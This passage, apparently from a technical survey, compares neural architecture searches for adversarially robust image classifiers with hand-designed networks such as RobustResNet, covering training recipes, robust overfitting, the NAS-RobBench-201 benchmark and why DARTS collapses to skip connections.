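Mok and colleagues used the same 12 networks to study which operations make a cell robust. They scored each network by the harmonic mean of its clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$, $2CR/(C+R)$, which is high only if both are high. After adversarial training, AdvRush scored 66.01, P-DARTS scored 64.10, and the networks found using the adversarial losses scored between 59.01 and 61.44.

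The AdvRush paper concludes that robust cells have more separable convolutions and fewer parameter-free operations. The table fits the first part better than the second. All the AdvRush networks have at least seven separable convolutions, and none of the six others has more than two. But the two groups overlap in their numbers of parameter-free operations. The network from the 50-epoch PGD search has five, the same number as two of the AdvRush networks, but it is among the least robust. Its other 11 operations are all dilated convolutions.

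The paper also suggests that a variety of operations helps, citing the two largest networks from the FGSM searches, which scored about as well as some AdvRush networks despite having fewer parameters. They did so only after ordinary training, where the robust accuracy in the score comes from FGSM. After adversarial training, both scored at least 2.6 points below every AdvRush network. Variety also didn't help the network from the ten-epoch FGSM search, the only one of the 11 in the table that uses all five kinds of operation. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.48%.

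Mok and colleagues found no clear relation between robustness and the width or depth of a cell. P-DARTS and two of the networks from the PGD searches have equally deep normal cells, but their accuracies under PGD-20 differ by about five points. The cells also differ in their operations, so this comparison doesn't show that depth is irrelevant.

Like Guo and colleagues, AdvRush attributes the robustness of DARTS-style networks to dense, complicated wiring. Its experiments can't test this, since every finished DARTS cell has the same number of connections. The comparison with hand-designed networks is also inconclusive. All the searched networks beat ResNet-18, but DenseNet-121 beat plain DARTS under AutoAttack and came within 0.2 points of RACL.

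## Comparison with hand-designed networks and random cells, 2020–2026

Few published comparisons of searched and hand-designed networks isolate the effect of architecture, because the networks usually differ in other ways.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison needs networks of roughly the same size, with the same training recipe, stopping point and test attack. The recipe alone can move robust accuracy by several points. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with three adversarial losses. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 52.4% with the ordinary loss on PGD examples, 55.9% with TRADES and 57.7% with MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images. This five-point spread is wider than most gaps between searched networks. Even an identical recipe can favour one architecture,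 as Mok and colleagues found when a change of weight decay moved DARTS from sixth place to second.

Parameter count and operations per image are both common measures of network size, and networks that match on one can differ on the other. On CIFAR-10, a typical residual network processes 32×32 feature maps in its first stage and 8×8 maps in its third. A convolution applies each of its weights at every position, of which there are 1,024 in the first stage and 64 in the third. Moving weights from the last stage to the first therefore keeps the parameter count the same but multiplies the operations those weights require by 16. WRN-34-R, a WideResNet with a reduced last stage, has 68.1 million parameters and needs 19.1 billion operations per image, while the ordinary WRN-34-12 has 66.5 million parameters and needs 9.6 billion operations.

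DSRNA is an example of how an unequal comparison can mislead. Hosseini and colleagues list its certified version, with 97.4% clean accuracy and 60.2% accuracy under PGD-20, beside the adversarially trained RobNet-free. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much clean accuracy robust models lose. None of his 98 robust CIFAR-10 models had a clean accuracy above 95.3%, although some were trained on hundreds of times as much data as DSRNA. Either DSRNA's clean and robust figures come from different training runs, or the attacks missed many adversarial examples.

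### Robust overfitting and the ResNet-18 baseline

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on the training images usually keeps rising. On test images, it often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, because the network increasingly fits the particular perturbed images it trains on. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) studied this effect, called robust overfitting. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images.

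RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack, lists a robust accuracy of 53.42% for the WideResNet from that 2020 work and 44.04% for one from Mądry and colleagues' paper. The first network is twice as wide, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to early stopping.

Guo and colleagues trained their baselines for 200 epochs, long enough for robust overfitting, and reported 47.1% accuracy under PGD-20 for WideResNet-28-10. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained the same architecture on PGD examples for 100 epochs, first cut the learning rate at epoch 75, and got 52.4%. They also used ten attack steps during training instead of seven, so the shorter schedule may explain only part of the gain.

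The ResNet-18 results support the same conclusion. Ning and colleagues' 110-epoch version beat the one in the RobNet paper by 6.4 points under PGD-100. The ResNet-18 in the AdvRush paper, which also had 200 epochs of seven-step PGD training, scored 43.22% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists two closely related 18-layer networks, from papers on faster adversarial training, at 43.21% and 43.93%. The long, compute-heavy training therefore did no better than methods designed to save computation. The leaderboard's best ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10 images reached 52.48%, helped by a better data augmentation strategy.

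A ResNet-18 trained this way for 200 epochs almost certainly scores lower than the architecture can, probably by six points or more. How much of that gap comes from robust overfitting is unknown, because none of these comparisons changed only the stopping point.

Searched networks also overfit, but architectures apparently lose different amounts of robust accuracy, so the flaw can affect how they compare. In the RobNet paper, RobNet-large-v2 led WideResNet-28-10 by 3.4 points under PGD-20. When Huang, Lu and colleagues trained both for 100 epochs with TRADES, WideResNet-28-10 led by 3.1 points. The new recipe added 8.8 points to the hand-designed network and 2.3 to the searched one.

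### Searched networks without adversarial training

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether an architecture can provide robustness by itself. They compared hand-designed and searched networks after ordinary training, using two attacks with a budget of 8/255: PGD with ten steps, and AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, with ten random restarts. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. VGG-16 is an older hand-designed network without skip connections, and NSGA-Net comes from an evolutionary search.

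| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.48% | 52.43% | 24.27% | 23.13% |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.74% | 53.53% | 26.21% | 24.35% |
| VGG-16 | 94.07% | 52.42% | 20.03% | 18.63% |
| DARTS | 97.03% | 58.53% | 7.09% | 6.10% |
| PC-DARTS | 97.05% | 60.55% | 9.84% | 8.36% |
| NSGA-Net | 96.94% | 66.08% | 11.10% | 9.82% |
| Random DARTS cells, average | 95.57% | – | 14.47% | 12.56% |
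| Ensemble of random DARTS cells | 93.77% | – | 21.68% | 20.78% |

The searched networks led under FGSM, but every hand-designed network beat every searched one under PGD. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the searched networks did not lead under FGSM either. DenseNet-169 had 61.9% top-5 accuracy, and the best searched network, ProxylessNAS, had 59.6%. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five the network scores highest.

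Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-designed networks are more robust on larger datasets and harder tasks. An important exception in their results is the EfficientNets, which they discuss separately and which are enlarged versions of a network found by search. EfficientNet-B4 had 17.0% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, compared with 10.5% for DenseNet-169. EfficientNet-B2 also beat DenseNet-169, by 0.9 points, with 9.1 million parameters instead of 14.2 million. On Flowers-102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the DARTS network beat every hand-designed network under PGD except VGG-16, which had been the weakest of them on CIFAR-10.

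The accuracies under PGD are also suspiciously high for networks that never trained on adversarial examples. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at 0.0% robust accuracy under the same budget. The ResNet-18 probably keeps 24% because the attack sometimes fails, for instance when the network is so confident that the gradient vanishes. AutoPGD can fail in the same way if it uses the cross-entropy loss. The 17-point gap between ResNet-18 and DARTS may therefore be partly due to PGD failing more often on one than the other.

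The networks also did not share a training recipe. Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights where they could and otherwise trained each network until it matched its published accuracy.

### Ensembles of random cells

Devaguptapu and colleagues drew random cells from the DARTS search space and trained them in the usual way to find out whether the space or the search method was at fault. Over four runs, these networks averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD, 4.6 points more than PC-DARTS, the best of the three searched cells from the same space. The standard deviation was 4.7 points, so some random cells were probably no better than the searched ones.

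They then divided the 20 cells of a standard DARTS network among several smaller networks, each built from a random design, with 12, 6 and 2 cells, for example. They also split the 600 training epochs according to the number of cells. If the split was proportional, these three networks would get 360, 180 and 60 epochs. A small linear network, trained for two epochs, combined the networks' outputs. They attacked the whole ensemble as one network.

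The ensemble reached 21.7% accuracy under PGD, nearly 12 points above PC-DARTS but only 7.2 points above the average single random cell. The standard deviation fell from 4.7 to 0.35 points, so the choice of cells mattered much less in an ensemble. The ensemble's clean accuracy was 3.3 points below that of PC-DARTS, and it was still less robust than a single ResNet-18.

Devaguptapu and colleagues infer that the search space is sound but the search methods need improving. DARTS and PC-DARTS optimized only clean accuracy, so it isn't surprising that their cells had no advantage under attack. The experiment shows that searching for clean accuracy doesn't also produce robustness, but it can't show whether searching for robustness would beat random selection.

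Adversarial training changes the ranking of networks, so rankings after ordinary training reveal little about adversarially trained cells. DARTS trailed ResNet-18 by 17 points under PGD in Devaguptapu and colleagues' tests, but led it by 4.6 points after Mok and colleagues had adversarially trained both. Mok and colleagues also found that RobNet-free had the lowest FGSM accuracy of seven networks after ordinary training, at 37.0%, but came second under PGD-20 after adversarial training.

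### Random DARTS cells as a control

An experiment could settle whether searched cells are more robust than random cells from the DARTS space by adversarially training both with the same recipe and attacking them in the same way. Neither the AdvRush nor the DSRNA comparison includes random cells trained this way, and this control seems to be missing from the literature on this search space.

*A3D* (2022), a platform for testing searches for robust architectures, includes random search alongside DARTS and PC-DARTS and measures robustness in several ways. But random search keeps the best candidate it finds, so its result is not the accuracy of an average random cell.

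Adversarially trained random cells from other search spaces include Guo and colleagues' 1,000 samples and those from Wu and colleagues' random search. Their accuracies aren't comparable with those of DARTS cells because the search spaces and training differ.

The closest substitutes for random cells within the DARTS space are the DARTS and P-DARTS cells in the AdvRush paper, since their searches did not optimize for robustness. Under AutoAttack, AdvRush was 3.3 points more accurate than DARTS and 1.5 points more accurate than P-DARTS. If random cells perform like these two, searching for robustness adds about two or three points. Random cells may perform differently, however. The adversarially trained networks that Mok and colleagues took from this space ranged from 46.2% to 53.7% accuracy under PGD-20, depending on the search, and random cells could fall anywhere in that range or outside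 it.

The control wouldn't need many networks. If eight random cells had a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of their average would be 0.7 points. That is precise enough to judge a lead of three points, though barely enough for a lead of 1.5.

### WRN-34-R and RobustResNet

Hand-designed networks have also improved since 2019, which raises the standard for searched cells. In 2021, Huang, Wang and colleagues based WRN-34-R on their finding that a smaller last stage makes a WideResNet more robust. They also looked for a rule for setting depth and width together, but found none that worked.

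In their paper of the following year, Huang, Lu and colleagues did find such a rule. They adversarially trained 343 networks with different depths and 512 with different widths. Depth and width by themselves hardly predicted robustness, but at any given budget of operations the networks differed considerably. The best ones had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the first two, and were deep and narrow overall. The researchers measured this by

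$$r_D = \frac{\sum_i D_i}{\sum_i D_i + \sum_i W_i},$$

where $D_i$ is the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ is its widening factor, which sets the number of channels. WideResNet-28-10 has four blocks and a factor of 10 in each stage, so $r_D = 12/42 = 0.29$. Robust accuracy peaked at about 0.7. Their smallest final network, RobustResNet-A1, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with factors of 5, 7 and 3, which gives $35/50 = 0.7$. It also uses a different residual block.

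The RobustResNet paper compared its networks with searched and hand-designed ones, all trained for 100 epochs with TRADES. It enlarged the AdvRush and RACL networks by adding channels and repeating the cell more often, until they needed about as many operations as WideResNet-28-10. The figures are averages of three training runs.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
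|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.20 | 84.62% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 | 5.10 | 84.57% | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| AdvRush, enlarged | 32.6 | 4.97 | 84.95% | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RACL, enlarged | 32.5 | 4.93 | 83.91% | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.11 | 85.46% | 54.42% | 26.75% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.60 | 84.93% | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 85.80% | 53.23% | 26.31% |
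| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 | 10.8 | 85.80% | 55.49% | 27.68% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 85.51% | 52.80% | 26.12% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 87.10% | 56.29% | 29.00% |

In Huang, Lu and colleagues' table of AutoAttack results, their RobustResNet-A1 leads three searched networks with equal operations: AdvRush by 1.5 points, RACL by 3.1 and RobNet-large-v2 by 6.9. Their RobustResNet-A2 leads AdvRush by 2.6 points but needs twice as many operations. Their appendix says their networks beat searched ones by at least 2.5 points, which is more than RobustResNet-A1's lead over AdvRush.

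This comparison is still the best evidence against the searched cells, because the networks share the same training recipe, operations and attack, and results varied little between training runs of the same network. WideResNet-28-10, the standard hand-designed baseline, is also competitive with searched networks. AdvRush beats it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, but the two are level on CIFAR-100. RACL is slightly behind WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and slightly ahead on CIFAR-100.

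Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned RobustResNet-A1's distribution of depth and width over hundreds of trained networks, while the searched cells kept the layout their designers gave them. This gives RobustResNet-A1 an advantage that has little to do with its block. In the group's tests, the tuned layout alone added about two points to ordinary WideResNets. Applying it to the AdvRush cell would show how much of the 1.5-point gap is due to the cell, and the result could well favour AdvRush.

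The size of the lead also depends on the training loss. Under PGD-20, RobustResNet-A1 beat WideResNet-28-10 by 5.2 points with the ordinary loss, 2.8 with TRADES and 1.7 with MART.

### Three criticisms of architecture search

Huang, Lu and colleagues make three criticisms of earlier robust searches, the first being that they optimize only the block and leave depth, width and activation functions to human designers. This applies to RobNet, RACL and AdvRush, and the gains from changing depth and width show that the restriction limited their robustness. A later search, *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024), addresses part of this criticism by also searching over where to place different cells and how many filters they have relative to one another.

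Their second criticism is that search is a black-box method that gives little insight into why an architecture is robust. This applies more to AdvRush than to RobNet, which came from a study of common patterns. But density and size vary together in those patterns, whereas a controlled experiment can change one feature at a time.

The third criticism is that search takes a lot of computation, and adversarial training makes this worse. But designing RobustResNet also took a lot of computation. Training 855 networks for 100 epochs each takes 85,500 epochs of adversarial training, and Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks in all. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their 1,000 candidates for 3,000 epochs in total, in addition to training the supernet. RobustResNet is hand-designed in that people chose the experiments and drew the rules from them, but the procedure resembles a very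 large grid search.

### Searched cells with few parameters

The evidence for searched cells is strongest for small networks. In Mok and colleagues' comparison, P-DARTS beat DenseNet-121 by 1.1 points under AutoAttack with half as many parameters, and AdvRush beat it by 2.6 points with 60% as many. AdvRush also did slightly better than an adversarially trained ResNet-50 listed on RobustBench, with 4.2 million parameters, about a sixth as many. It reached 87.30% clean accuracy and 50.05% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.03% and 49.25% for the ResNet-50.

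The savings in parameters probably extend to computation. The enlarged AdvRush network needs about 150 million operations per million parameters, nearly the same ratio as WideResNet-28-10. If the ratio is similar for the original version, a cell with few parameters also needs few operations.

Better training of hand-designed networks narrows the advantage of searched cells. The best ResNet-18 on RobustBench without extra data is 2.4 points more robust than AdvRush, although it has almost three times as many parameters and its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower. The same training might also raise AdvRush's accuracy, but nobody in these comparisons tried it. The smallest RobustResNet has 19.2 million parameters, so the comparison with RobustResNets doesn't cover the smaller sizes at which searched cells look best.

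### The RobustBench leaders in 2026

No entry on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists an architecture from a robust search. WideResNet-94-16 leads with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, after training with 300 million synthetic images. The same network with MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in the network's features, is second. This version has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the operator. Bunzel ranks the models by AutoAttack alone and therefore lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust.

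The CIFAR-100 leaderboard on RobustBench also has no entry that names a searched network. WideResNet-70-16 leads it with 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the top model under AutoAttack is Swin-L with MeanSparse, at 62.12%. Swin-L is a hand-designed vision transformer.

Leaderboard scores reflect data and network size more than the merits of search. On CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% in 2020 without extra data and 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million synthetic images. That gain of 13.6 points is twice AdvRush's lead over the poorly trained ResNet-18 in its own paper. Bunzel notes that the newest RobustBench model dates from 2024. No entry uses a searched cell with the same data, so the leaderboard can't show how one would perform.

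Results for hand-designed networks suggest that architecture would matter less with stronger training and more data. RobustResNet-A1 was 2.8 points more accurate than WideResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack after basic TRADES training. The lead was 1.9 points with longer training and better data augmentation, and 0.9 points with 500,000 extra images. A WideResNet-70-16 with a redesigned architecture, near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, scores 71.07%, only 0.4 points more than the standard version trained on the same number of synthetic images.

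## Adversarially training every network in one search space, 2023–2024

The DARTS space contains roughly $10^{18}$ networks, too many to adversarially train them all, so nobody knows how robust its best cell is or how close any search has come to it. Wu and colleagues instead adversarially trained every network in a smaller space. Their dataset, NAS-RobBench-201, gives each network's clean and robust accuracy, so researchers can compare a search with both random selection and the true optimum. In their 2026 survey, Gambella and colleagues describe it as a common evaluation framework for future work.

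### Six edges and five operations

Dong and Yang (2020) built the space in *NAS-Bench-201* to compare searches for clean accuracy. A cell has an input node, two intermediate nodes and an output node. An edge runs from each node to every later one, giving six edges, and each edge carries one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, the identity or "zero". This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible cells.

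Many of the networks in the search space are the same network written in different ways. For example, if the edge from the input to the first intermediate node is the identity operation, that node holds a copy of the input. The second intermediate node then receives the same values from the input and the first node, so swapping the operations on those two edges doesn't change the network's output. Removing such duplicates leaves 6,466 distinct networks.

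Everything outside the cell is fixed. An initial convolution leads into three stages, each with five identical cells. The stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels, and a residual block between stages halves the image resolution. A cell can have any number of active edges from zero to six, so researchers can use this space, unlike that of DARTS, to test whether dense connections help.

### Two datasets from the same space

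Jung and colleagues (2023) measured the accuracy of the 6,466 networks under common attacks and image corruptions after ordinary training, without adversarial training. *NERO-Net* (2026), a paper on evolving robust networks, argues against relying on adversarial training in a search because it makes the architecture's contribution difficult to isolate.

Wu and colleagues instead trained every network from scratch for 50 epochs on adversarial examples, generated by seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16×16 pixels. With three random seeds per dataset, the project took about 58,000 training runs and 107,000 GPU hours. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD-20 at budgets of 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255.

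To compare the two datasets, Wu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each accuracy with its rank and measures how far the ranks differ. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of network $i$, and no networks tie, the correlation among $n$ networks is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

If one test ranks five networks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences in rank add up to 4, so Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

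The table shows how well several measures on CIFAR-10 predict the ranking of networks by accuracy under PGD at 8/255 after adversarial training. The FGSM and PGD measures use the same budget.

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy, adversarial training | 0.998 |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy, ordinary training | 0.937 |
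| PGD accuracy, ordinary training | 0.382 |

Robustness to PGD after ordinary training is by far the worst predictor. Its correlation is 0.382 among 6,466 networks, so by the formula above, a network's two ranks typically differ by about 2,100 places (root mean square). If the order were random, they would differ by about 2,600.

Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) give a likely reason in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*. Under strong attacks, the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks can drop to near zero, which makes the data uninformative because the ranking then depends on a handful of images. It may even rank bad networks above good ones, since a network that always predicts the same class gets 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, while an accurate network that PGD fools every time gets 0%.

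Jung and colleagues' dataset is therefore a poor guide for anyone who plans to train adversarially. The most robust cells in the two datasets also use noticeably different operations. Ordinary training may isolate the architecture's contribution, which is the aim in *NERO-Net*, but any contribution it isolates mostly disappears once the networks are trained adversarially.

### Clean accuracy as a guide to robust accuracy

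The correlation of 0.985 suggests that a search might be able to skip the PGD evaluation and keep the candidate with the best clean accuracy, since adversarially trained networks rank almost the same on clean images as under PGD. It would still have to train every candidate adversarially. The correlation of 0.970 suggests that a search could save much more computation by using ordinary training to rank the cells and adversarially training only the chosen one.

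However, a correlation over the whole space is not very informative about its best networks. Even at 0.985, a network's two ranks typically differ by about 320 places, which is a lot for someone looking for the top ten. The space's many very weak cells raise the overall correlation, because almost any sensible measure can distinguish them from cells that learn well. Near the top, networks differ by a point or less, so small differences between clean and robust performance can reorder them.

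Wu and colleagues' plots fit this explanation. The clean and robust rankings agree well among the weaker networks but less well among the stronger ones. Dong and Yang had seen something similar with clean accuracy alone. The correlation between validation and test results fell sharply when they kept only the top networks.

### Searching with a known optimum

Wu and colleagues ran random search, regularized evolution (which discards the oldest cells) and local search 100 times each on CIFAR-10, with 150 queries per run. Each query looked up one cell's accuracy, which a real search would need an adversarial training run to measure.

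Local search usually starts from a random cell and tries its neighbours, which differ from it on one edge. It moves to the best neighbour and repeats until no neighbour is better. Each cell has $6 \times 4 = 24$ neighbours, so 150 queries allow about six moves, enough to change every edge once.

The table also includes two differentiable searches and four that score networks without training them. The guide is the accuracy used as the search objective. The optimum is the cell with the highest robust accuracy averaged over the FGSM and PGD tests.

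| Search | Guide | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | – | 79.4% | 48.2% |
| Local search | PGD | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Local search | FGSM | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Local search | Clean | 79.6% | 47.8% |
| Regularized evolution | PGD | 78.9% | 47.8% |
| Regularized evolution | Clean | 79.1% | 47.6% |
| Random search | PGD | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| Random search | Clean | 77.9% | 47.0% |
| KNAS | No training | 76.7% | 47.2% |
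| EigenNAS | No training | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | No training | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASI | No training | 66.6% | 37.9% |
| AdvRush | Validation loss and curvature | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | Validation loss | 33.2% | 21.3% |

Measuring robustness during the search helps only slightly. With local search, it raised accuracy under PGD by 0.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. The gains under PGD were 0.2 points for evolution and 0.1 for random search. Guiding local search with FGSM instead of PGD made no difference, which agrees with Ning and colleagues' finding that FGSM is good enough for ranking candidates trained against PGD.

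The choice of search method mattered more. Local search beat random search by a full point and came within 0.1 points of the optimum. Searched and random cells received the same training, a comparison missing from the DARTS space. Random search is a strong baseline because the best of 150 draws lies on average in the top 0.7% of the space. Three of the four searches without training matched random search, while the fourth, NASI, fell nine points short.

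### Why DARTS and AdvRush failed

DARTS scored 26 points below random search, and AdvRush 14 points below. The poor DARTS result was expected, because Dong and Yang had already run its first-order and second-order versions three times each in this space, and every run produced a cell with the identity operation on all six edges. After ordinary training, that cell had a clean accuracy of 54.30%, while the cells from random search averaged 93.70%.

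A cell made only of identities multiplies its input by four. If the input is $x$, the first intermediate node holds $x$, the second holds $x + x = 2x$, and the output is $x + x + 2x = 4x$. All 15 cells in the network do this, so only the few layers outside them can learn.

Researchers call this failure a collapse to skip connections, another name for identity operations. It starts with the way DARTS blends operations. An edge that computes a convolution and the identity together forms a residual connection, which makes the supernet easier to train. *Fair DARTS* (2019) attributes the collapse to unfair competition between the operations. Their softmax weights must sum to 1, so the identity gains weight at the convolutions' expense. The finished cell then keeps only one operation per edge, which breaks up the residual connection that had made the identity useful. *DARTS-* (2020) likewise distinguishes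 the identity's role in helping the supernet train from its role as a candidate for the final network, and a large architecture parameter could reflect either.

In *Λ-DARTS*, Movahedi, Adabinejad and colleagues (2022) investigated why the collapse goes so far in this space. All cells share one set of architecture parameters, but they do not all benefit from the same operations. In their measurements, cells near the network's input favoured convolutions, while cells near its output favoured the identity. The later cells also sent larger gradients to the shared parameters, which shifted those parameters towards the identity.

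The gradients from different cells were nearly orthogonal, so they could not cancel out, and the search could converge only where the softmax gradient was close to zero. For two operations with weights $p$ and $1-p$, the gradient that reaches the architecture parameters is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 once one operation has 99% of the weight. DARTS therefore tends to give one operation nearly all the weight, whether or not that operation is the best. The problem is worse in deeper supernets, and the supernet for this space is deeper than the eight-cell network in the original DARTS search.

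Results from *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) also point to the identity as the cause. DARTS did well in three other search spaces that don't include the identity. In the NAS-Bench-201 space, a variant that avoided the collapse reached 92.66% clean accuracy after ordinary training.

The collapse almost certainly explains the DARTS result on the robustness benchmark. Wu and colleagues ran the first-order version from Dong and Yang's code library, the same method that had ended with the identity operation on all six edges every time. Visitors to Wu and colleagues' project page can set the operation on each edge and see the accuracies, so looking up the all-identity cell would confirm this.

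It is less clear whether AdvRush collapsed. It begins with 50 epochs of plain DARTS, after which the identity may already dominate. The curvature penalty that follows does little to reduce that dominance, since the identity is linear and adds no curvature. But the same cell can't score both 21.3% and 33.0%, so if DARTS ended with six identities, AdvRush must have kept at least one other operation and collapsed only partly, if at all.

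The AdvRush result may not be evidence against low curvature as a goal, because the underlying DARTS search is probably the cause.

Dong and Yang suspected that the default settings of DARTS suit its original search space but not theirs. AdvRush, searching that original space, found one of the most robust cells. The result still shows that a search method can fail badly when researchers apply it to a new space without adjusting it.

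### Removing edges

Wu and colleagues also grouped the cells by how many of their six edges use the "zero" operation and reported the most robust cell in each group. The last column shows PGD accuracy as a share of clean accuracy, calculated from their figures.

| Edges removed | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | PGD as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% | 61% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% | 61% |
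| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% | 60% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% | 60% |

The best cell uses all six edges, and robust accuracy falls with every edge removed. This agrees with RobNet's finding that denser cells were more robust, and here each network had its own weights instead of shared ones. Removing two edges lowers robust accuracy by only 1.2 points, removing a third lowers it by another 2.7, and removing a fourth by another 12.5.

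The large drop at the end may be due more to the loss of shortcuts than to lower density. Three edges are enough for two convolutions in a row with an identity connection around them, which is the basic pattern of a ResNet. With only two edges, a cell has at most one path from input to output, so no shortcut can bypass a convolution. Stacking 15 such cells gives a plain deep network, which is much harder to train.

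Network size is another possible explanation, as it was for RobNet, because sparser cells have room for fewer convolutions. The groups also contain different numbers of cells. Before duplicates are removed, 4,096 cells use all six edges and only 240 use two, and the best of a large group tends to be better than the best of a small one. Comparing average accuracies for cells with equal numbers of convolutions would be a better test of density.

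Denser connections seem to make these networks better classifiers in general, and robust accuracy rises along with clean accuracy. The last column shows that PGD accuracy is about 60% of clean accuracy in every group, which suggests that extra edges don't improve robustness specifically.

Tests on corrupted images fit this reading. Wu and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, to the CIFAR-10 test images. For 14 of them, the networks' ranking at the highest severity correlated above 0.9 with their ranking under PGD. The exception was reduced contrast, with a correlation of −0.57.

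The edge-removal experiment was originally meant to check whether PGD overestimates the robustness of sparse or dense cells. At a budget of 3/255, the gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy more than PGD did only for the cell with four edges removed, to 44.3% compared with 45.3% under PGD. PGD missed some adversarial examples for that cell, so the true drop at the end of the table may be slightly larger.

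### The ten most robust cells

The ten cells with the highest average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are very similar. The most common operation is a 3×3 convolution on five of the six edges and the identity on the remaining edge, which Wu and colleagues number 4. If they number the edges in the usual order, that edge connects the input directly to the output, and the typical top cell is a dense block of convolutions with a residual connection around it.

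Cells that fit this pattern are large as well as densely connected. A 3×3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution, while pooling and the identity have none, so a cell with five 3×3 convolutions is among the largest in the space. Adding weights isn't always best, since the identity does better on one edge, but the top ten cells aren't enough to separate the benefit of connections from that of capacity.

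Cells that were robust on CIFAR-10 were also generally robust on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which supports searching on a small dataset first. As with clean and robust accuracy, a high correlation between rankings over the whole space doesn't guarantee that the best cell stays the best, as Qian and colleagues found with RNAS.

### A small space with short training

The space has only 6,466 networks, far fewer than that of DARTS. Local search may do so well partly because six changes are enough to reach any cell. In a larger space, 150 queries would cover a much smaller share of the networks. The benchmark also fixes depth and width, which Huang, Lu and colleagues found to matter a great deal for robustness, and it contains no vision transformers.

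The networks are small. A network with five 3×3 convolutions per cell has about 1.3 million weights, less than a third of the 4.2 million in AdvRush's network from the DARTS space. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks learn poorly from adversarial examples, so an extra convolution may help more here than in a large network.

Each network was trained for 50 epochs, compared with 200 for the RobNet and AdvRush networks. A short schedule leaves less time for robust overfitting, but it favours cells that learn quickly. All networks also used the same training settings, including a weight decay of 0.0001, and the ranking of the top cells could be as sensitive to weight decay as the ranking in the AdvRush paper.

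Another reason to give little weight to small differences near the optimum is that the searches apparently chose cells on the same images that determined their final scores, since Wu and colleagues divide CIFAR-10 into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images with no validation set. The optimum is also the highest of 6,466 measured averages, so some of its lead is probably luck. A gap of 0.1 points corresponds to ten test images, too few to distinguish local search from one that always finds the optimum.

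## Searching for clean and robust accuracy together, 2019–2026

Adversarial training makes a network more robust but less accurate on clean images. In the *NERO-Net* experiments on CIFAR-10, replacing ordinary training with adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the evolved network NSGA-Net from 95.6% to 84.9% and raised its accuracy under PGD-20 from 0% to about 43%. A search that scores only robust accuracy could reduce clean accuracy further, so several groups have searched for both at once.

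The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is much milder across architectures than across training methods. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where every network had the same adversarial training, the two goals conflicted only among the best networks, and then by a few tenths of a percentage point.

### One weighted score or a Pareto front

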